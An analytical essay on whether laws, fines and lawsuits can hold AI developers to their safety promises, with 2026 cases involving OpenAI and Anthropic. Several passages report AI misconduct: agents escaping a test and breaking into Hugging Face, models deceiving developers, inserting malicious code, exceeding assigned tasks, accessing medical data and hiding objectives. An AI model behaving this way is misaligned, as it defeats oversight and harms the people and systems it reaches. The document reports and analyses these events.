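Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law on consumer deception, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company said something, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter that affected their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Members of the public can't sue under Section 5.

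Courts and regulators can most easily act against false claims about what a developer already does. "We test every model for hacking skills before release" is either true or false when the developer says it. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company that meant its promise and later changed its mind didn't deceive anyone when it made it. The promise may also not have affected customers' decisions to buy. A firm that wanted a chatbot to answer its email would probably have bought one whatever the developer had said about pausing.

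The FTC has sometimes challenged a company for changing a promise. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

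A developer that withdraws a safety promise is in a somewhat similar position to Gateway if customers bought its product while the promise applied. But Gateway still held its customers' data, so its new policy took something away from them. It is much harder to say what a Claude subscriber lost when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

A company that breaks Section 5 of the FTC Act for the first time is usually ordered to stop, and faces large fines only if it disobeys the order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An FTC case could therefore turn a developer's vague promise into a precise order backed by large fines, but the developer would pay little for the first breach. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports from the autumn of 2026 that the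 FTC was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The FTC doesn't seem to have sued any of them over a safety promise so far.

The states have their own consumer laws and have moved faster. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively and ignored warnings about its dangers. By mid-November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT, alleging that it harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model. Because people use ChatGPT every day, the states can point to customers who may have relied on what OpenAI said. The suits have little bearing on promises about models that nobody outside the company can use.

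California's latest suit concerns a promise much closer to the kind that matters in a crunch period. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says the company actually removed safeguards from those models, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

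*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

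California's unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but the total could be much larger because judges have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as one violation. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted misleading communications one by one, and the penalty came to about $302 million. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state would first need good evidence that OpenAI's statements about its testing had reached those users.

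The nuisance claim requires California to show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably interferes with rights that the whole public shares. A court can then order the company to end the danger. The claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so a developer that avoided the deception claim by saying less would be just as exposed to this one.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have stronger rights than customers. Anyone who buys or sells a company's shares can sue it if they can prove that it misstated an important fact, did so knowingly or recklessly, and caused their loss. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy in a first share offering can sue over an important falsehood or omission in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

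Anthropic's offering raised up to $81 billion. If the company had hidden a serious breach of its safety policy, and news of it cut the value of those shares by 10%, investors could claim up to about $8 billion. The company could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

A securities fraud claim needs a false statement of fact, and a lot of safety language makes no factual claim. "We monitor every training run" can be checked, but "Safety guides everything we do" is puffery, the legal term for praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholders' suit against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its code of ethics before its chief executive resigned for violating it. The court treated the code as aspirational, not as a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it. Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier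 Safety Roadmap "not hard commitments", so a court would probably treat them similarly.

More specific safety claims can lead to penalties. In January 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.

Many of a developer's most important statements are opinions, such as "We believe the risk is very low." The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a company can be liable for an opinion in its offering documents if it doesn't sincerely hold that opinion, or if it leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it. If a developer told investors that its safeguards were adequate and left out an evaluator's warning that they weren't, it could be liable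 even if its executives sincerely disagreed with the evaluator.

A company can protect itself by disclosing risks, as Anthropic does in its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. An investor who received these warnings would find it hard to claim later that Anthropic had concealed the danger.

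The filing is also carefully worded. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the company's safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". By disclosing that this has already happened, Anthropic avoids a mistake that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was accused of making. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a claim that Alphabet had misled them by presenting a security problem as a possibility when it had already happened.

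Disclosing risks protects Anthropic mainly against claims by its own investors. Somebody hurt by a model wouldn't lose a claim because Anthropic had warned its shareholders, and might even quote the warning in court. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that the company lists its own public statements about AI risk among the things that "may be used against us in litigation". A developer that has published descriptions of how its safeguards fail would struggle to convince a judge that it didn't know about those failures.

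Chakravorti's main complaint is that the prospectus covers AI's potential harm to shareholders but not to everyone else. Securities law has the same limitation. It encourages a developer to describe a danger fully but doesn't stop the developer from then taking that risk. Shareholders also can't sue for damages unless they have lost money. If Anthropic secretly skipped a safeguard and its share price rose, shareholders would have no damages to claim, even though they have the strongest legal rights.

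Since 1995 a federal safe harbour has protected many companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. It applies if the company gave meaningful warnings alongside the statement, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, so it didn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus, including the expectations about future models on which the company based its November announcement about AI research.

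This exclusion matters less because courts had already developed a similar defence. They may dismiss a legal claim over a forecast if specific warnings near it would have kept a reasonable investor from being misled, and Anthropic had written 94 pages of warnings.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it can use the safe harbour for later statements. Suppose it tells shareholders that it plans to keep its 14-day wait before using new models in research, then drops the wait a month later. Shareholders would probably have to prove that Anthropic knew the plan was false when it announced it, and even that might not be enough if the announcement came with suitable warnings. The law is therefore stricter about a developer's forecasts when it first sells shares than it is afterwards.

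### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance or about catastrophic risks from their models. The law excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect fines for violations.

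Under SB 53, the developer still decides most of what its framework contains. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in February that the law sets a low minimum, which is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this design on the grounds that companies hold most of the technical knowledge and that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policies. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it.

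Developers can also change their frameworks. If a change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer in a crunch could apparently loosen a rule, start a training run the next day that the old rule would have forbidden, and explain the change a month later.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53. It caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

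The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they are complying by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. A company can be fined for breaking the Act but not merely for departing from the Code, though a departure could help show that it broke the Act.

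| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories give it to the AI Office and sometimes publish a summary |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories agree to |
| False statements | Forbids them, about both the framework and catastrophic risks | Forbids them | Allows fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
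| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement so far | Public complaints by the Midas Project; no announced fine | Not yet in force | Power to fine since August 2026; no announced fine |

The Midas Project has done most of the public work of enforcing SB 53. It first accused OpenAI of violating the law in February 2026, and by September it was alleging at least three violations that year, Forlini reports. OpenAI maintains that it complies. Attorney General Bonta's office said in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and Hirst and Hossain note that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". If the state decides not to take a developer to court under SB 53, a watchdog can't do so itself.

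Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. This may be because the break-in doesn't fit neatly into any of the types of incident that developers must report, which Regulatory Oversight (2025) summarises. Most of these involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining type is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls outside testing, in a way that significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and injured nobody.

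*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed before it passed. This counts in OpenAI's favour, although it would have been difficult to argue for leaving the law unchanged after the hack.

### How large the fines are

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, about eight minutes of revenue would pay SB 53's largest fine for one violation, and about 24 minutes would pay the RAISE Act's largest fine.

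The maximum European fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue. If Anthropic's revenue were $16.8 billion every quarter, the maximum would be roughly $2 billion. The Commission bases the limit on the previous year's turnover, so it would be lower for a fast-growing developer.

In the invented crunch example, it would take a direct penalty of $12.5 billion to stop the developer from breaking its promise, or $3.5 billion if outsiders were certain to find out. Even the maximum European penalty is smaller than either amount, and California would have to penalize 3,500 separate violations to reach $3.5 billion.

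Even when a fine is small, a court's finding that a developer broke the law could alarm customers, help other plaintiffs and embarrass executives. Company lawyers also tend to take a legal duty more seriously than a voluntary commitment. But most of these effects depend on reputation, which matters less in a crunch.

### Do these laws reward weak frameworks?

If the law punishes a developer for departing from its own framework, the legally safest framework is one that requires very little. A company that promises weekly tests breaks the law if it misses a week, but a promise to test "as appropriate" is very hard to break. On this view, SB 53 penalises the developers that promise the most.

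This objection is stronger when the fine is larger. Suppose an ambitious framework earns a developer trust worth $50 million more than a vague one would, but the developer has a 30% chance of accidentally breaching it, compared with 2% for the vague one. If the fine is $1 million, the ambitious framework adds only $280,000 to the developer's expected fines, so the developer chooses it. If the fine is $2 billion, it adds $560 million, and the developer chooses the vague one. Raising California's fines enough that they might deter breaches would therefore make the objection much more serious, unless the law also said more about what a framework must contain.

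There isn't much evidence yet that SB 53 has weakened any framework. Anthropic was already discussing dropping its promise to pause by January 2025, before California had enacted the law, though the timing of the change, eight weeks after the law took effect, looks suspicious. OpenAI's separate document for regulators is a better example of how the law could weaken a framework, since a company with two frameworks can keep its ambitions in one and its legal duties in the other.

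OpenAI's separate document is also the best evidence against the objection, because in one respect it is stricter than the older framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the European Code requires its signatories to assess. The Midas Project found no assessment for loss of control in the older framework, so the Code's minimum requirements seem to have led OpenAI to make a stricter promise, which SB 53 then made binding in California.

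Supporters of SB 53 can also reply that the law at least makes weak frameworks visible. Because it forbids false statements, a developer with low standards has to publish them honestly, and legislators can compare them with its rivals' standards. Ziosi expects California's experience to inform stricter policies later. That would help, but it gives developers another reason for caution, since a company may prefer not to write down its best practices if it suspects they will become the legal minimum for everyone.

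The objection is right about the direction of the incentive, and it supports setting minimum standards. But it is a weak argument for letting developers ignore their own frameworks, because before 2026 they could write an ambitious framework and break it without any legal consequence.

### Weeks against years

The Hugging Face case shows how fast a determined state can move. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others wrote to the company, complaining that it had never confirmed that its testing environment was actually isolated. Fifteen states joined this effort, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California had opened a formal investigation by September. It served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part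 of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

That is quick for a government, but nearly 17 weeks passed before a judge had anything to decide. In the meantime, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it. Twenty-one months after Musk filed his suit, he learned that he had filed it too late. Vale settled more than four years after its dam collapsed.

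A penalty that comes years later can still deter a developer, but it has to be bigger. If the developer in the crunch example gives a late fine half the weight of an immediate one, the penalty needed to deter it doubles from $12.5 billion to $25 billion.

Judges can act within days when necessary. A plaintiff who wants an emergency order must generally show that they are likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. A dangerous training run might well threaten such harm, but it is much harder to show a likely win when only the developer has the evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. An employee could supply the missing evidence, and SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers. But Regulatory Oversight points out that whistleblowers who sue over retaliation can win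 only court orders and their lawyers' fees.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is a stronger power than any in SB 53. But the AI Act mainly covers models that developers put on the market. The Commission would find it harder to act against models that a company keeps for its own research, which may be the more dangerous kind in a crunch.

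OpenAI's memorandum with California might support the fastest case. If the Foundation's safety committee ordered a halt and management released the model anyway, the state would only have to show a judge the agreement and the committee's order. It wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or work out what an ambiguous threshold meant. But this depends on the committee being willing to order a halt.

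Lawsuits and investigations can also bring out information long before they are resolved. Musk's trial put Brockman's personal journal and testimony about the 2023 board dispute into the public record. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Customers, recruits and legislators can act on that information now, though the court may take years to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

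## When developers paid a price to keep their word

The law seldom forces developers to keep safety promises, but developers have sometimes accepted real losses to hold to a limit. In 2026 Anthropic gave up government business to keep two restrictions on military use of its models, and OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model due out within weeks. How much outsiders can learn about either company from these decisions depends on whether a careless developer would have done the same for other reasons.

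### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses that it denies ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to those two limits.

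In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

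On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress intended for saboteurs, and cut the company off from his department and the department's affiliates. He also threatened to do the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

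About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

The contract was a small loss, worth up to $200 million over two years, an amount Anthropic earned in about 26 hours at its third-quarter rate. The ban on dealing with military contractors threatened far more of its revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing at least half its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

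Anthropic may have avoided much of that loss, because Judge Lin, who heard the case in California, suspended the measures on 26 March. But Anthropic had refused a month earlier, when it couldn't know that a court would help. The loss it expected then is better evidence of its priorities than the loss it eventually suffered.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic has won one case and lost another, because Hegseth designated it under two different laws. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under that law and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

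On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the broader 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". So the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its supply chain.

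On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the court docket, lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

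The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. The appeals court held that it was for refusing a contract term. Judge Lin thought the public criticism was decisive. She noted that Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, told Amodei the day after the designation that "we are very close here" on a contract. If Judge Lin is right, a company that had refused quietly might have lost much less. But Hegseth's threat was about the refusal itself, so Anthropic knew that refusing could be very expensive.

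### Why Anthropic might have refused

The government said Anthropic refused for publicity. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael accused Anthropic in a memorandum of exploiting the negotiations for public relations. The dispute probably did improve Anthropic's standing with some people it wanted to impress. Employees of OpenAI and Google, the kind of researchers it would like to hire, filed a brief supporting it.

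Refusing to sign would have been a very risky way to seek publicity, though. Anthropic could have objected loudly and then signed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company told investors the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

Fear of liability may have played some part, since Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was that Claude would make mistakes, and a mistake that killed people could bring lawsuits and public anger. But a military supplier can often limit its legal exposure, and fear of liability wouldn't explain why Anthropic risked several billion dollars to avoid a danger it might have handled with a contract clause. A shortage of computing power is an even weaker explanation, because the company had been trying to keep the government's business.

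Principle is the most convincing explanation, at least for these two limits. Anthropic's leaders seem to have had a high *V* in the condition for keeping a promise, where *V* is how bad they themselves would consider a breach. They were also in a strong position. In April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Claude Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A weaker company with the same principles might have had to give in.

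The limits may also have been slightly flexible. Michael, who had handled the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic also can't see how the military uses Claude or technically stop a forbidden use. It kept a promise about which contract it would sign, which is much easier to check than a promise about what Claude would do afterwards.

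On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it didn't want to be the only developer bound by one. Two days later it refused to give up its military limits, although it was alone in holding to them. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department.

The presence of rivals therefore can't fully explain which promises Anthropic keeps. Keeping the military limits threatened its revenue, but it could keep training better models, whereas a long pause would have threatened its ability to keep up with rivals. Everyone would also have known if Anthropic had signed without the limits, while the old promise to pause depended on Anthropic's own ambiguous tests. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a clear limit, but much weaker evidence that it would let a rival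 overtake it.

The appeals ruling may make similar promises harder to keep. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Under the majority's reading, even training a model to refuse certain tasks can help qualify its developer as a risk.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's demand, arguing that a supplier of critical AI shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. This is a serious objection to private companies setting such limits, but it doesn't change the evidence that Anthropic kept one under pressure.

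### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That would have made its tendency to overstep more dangerous.

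OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the scores or said what score would have passed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

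The model OpenAI was already selling makes its bar even harder to locate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it called the model its most aligned yet (The Next Web, *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). But on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale, so its bar apparently fell somewhere between the two models.

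The cancellation is hard to classify as a kept promise, because the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework mostly concern what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved. The decision fits the company's statement that responsible development requires a willingness to slow down when protections are insufficient. But if OpenAI had released the model, nobody outside the company could have shown that it had broken a promise.

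Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who inside the company made it. If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee overruled executives who wanted to launch, that would be the first public evidence that the committee can block a launch in practice. If the executives made the decision, outsiders still don't know what would happen if they and the committee disagreed.

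The hold on GPT-6.1 seems to be permanent, but OpenAI said it would keep the underlying base model and use it for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety problems. Mowshowitz was already reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months past the planned launch for a replacement.

Even a short delay hurt OpenAI. The news came out the day before DevDay, its event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit and doubts that it was merely seeking attention, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A newspaper broke the story, which is also slight evidence against a publicity stunt. But OpenAI signed the White House accord the next day, so it was a convenient time to look responsible.

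A shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason, because OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before. Computing power was scarce, though. Earlier that month, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its capacity. Another popular model might have made this worse.

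Liability is a better alternative explanation. State attorneys general were already investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and California subpoenaed OpenAI at about the same time. If OpenAI had knowingly released a model that exceeded its instructions and the model had harmed a customer, the customer could have used the company's own test results as strong evidence in a lawsuit.

Ordinary quality control could also explain the cancellation, because an agent that lies about whether it has finished a job is a bad product. Baronchelli compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate it. A careless developer might well have cancelled this model too, though perhaps not a model whose faults would mainly harm people other than its customers.

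### Restraint that a government imposes

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

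Anthropic withdrew the models under an order that a careless developer would also have obeyed, so the withdrawal is not evidence about Anthropic's character. For customers, the effect was much like that of a voluntary hold, since powerful models disappeared and came back. Lawfare also reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A request leaves a developer more choice than an order, but a company has little reason to refuse when it knows the government can follow up with export controls.

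The table applies the formula for updating trust to the three main cases. The percentages of developers are invented, and the outsider starts with 50% trust.

| What the developer did | Careful developers that would do it | Careless developers that would do it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Obeyed the export-control order | 100% | 100% | 50% |

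Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is the most informative of the three because the government was pushing the other way, so nobody can explain it as obedience. Outsiders can still learn more from it about how Anthropic treats military customers than about whether it would pause.

The June order also makes later restraint harder to interpret. A developer that now withholds a risky model may be acting on principle or may want to act before the Commerce Department does. OpenAI could have had both motives in September.

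People who care more about preventing harm than about judging companies might still prefer a government order. Jackson argues that relying on private companies to decide is "negligent and naive", because OpenAI's competitors have strong incentives to launch despite safety concerns. An order can stop a careless developer as well as a careful one. But the Pentagon dispute shows that a government can also use its power to remove limits a developer has set, so such orders would need rules and judicial review.

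### What made these limits possible to keep

Anthropic's limits on military use had three features that most safety promises lack. They named two forbidden uses in fairly plain language. Hegseth's deadline, set to the hour, put them to a public test. A breach would also have been obvious, because it would have meant signing a contract without them. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators was similarly easy to check, and the company kept it within about a month.

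GPT-6.1 Astra had none of these features, since OpenAI used an unpublished standard and tests that only it could see. A developer can therefore show restraint without a clear promise, but outsiders have little basis to predict whether it will do so again. If the next model scores slightly better and OpenAI releases it, outsiders won't know whether the model met the same standard or OpenAI changed it.

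Anthropic risked a lot of revenue and OpenAI lost some weeks of sales, but both could continue the research that keeps them among the leading developers. No leading developer in the 2026 cases gave up its competitive position to keep a promise. Anthropic came closest with its training delay in November, which may have set it back only a few days.

### The models that stay inside

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) cites the sources as saying that the models were far more capable than anything on sale, and that some had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were reportedly debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell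 narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Both replies were forecasts, and neither named a model, a test or a date. Six days later Anthropic announced that it was pausing new launches, which makes its reply more believable.

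More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they were anonymous and both companies have thousands of employees. Some may also have had a financial reason to talk. Anthropic's shares had begun trading five days earlier, and employees who own shares can benefit when investors hear that the company has something very powerful in reserve. That seems unlikely to explain the whole report, since news of models that nobody can control is also alarming to investors and could bring new regulation. But the report is better evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies than of how dangerous any particular model is.

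Keeping a model for internal use may also be the kind of restraint that involves the least sacrifice, since the developer avoids lawsuits from customers and can still use the model to build the next one. A developer that cared only about winning the race might therefore withhold its best model and describe the decision as caution.

The danger inside the company would remain, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Jackson adds that OpenAI's agents also accessed Australian government medical data, and that the company seems to have waited weeks before telling officials. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misbehaviour during internal use could introduce weaknesses into future models.

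Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". That is the right standard, but cancelling GPT-6.1's launch wasn't enough to meet it, because OpenAI kept building from the same base model. To judge whether OpenAI met it, outsiders would also need to know which employees and agents could still use GPT-6.1, what systems it could reach, and who was monitoring it. Anthropic's experimental wait before it uses a new model in research lasts only 14 days, and it is one of the few limits on internal use that either company has announced.
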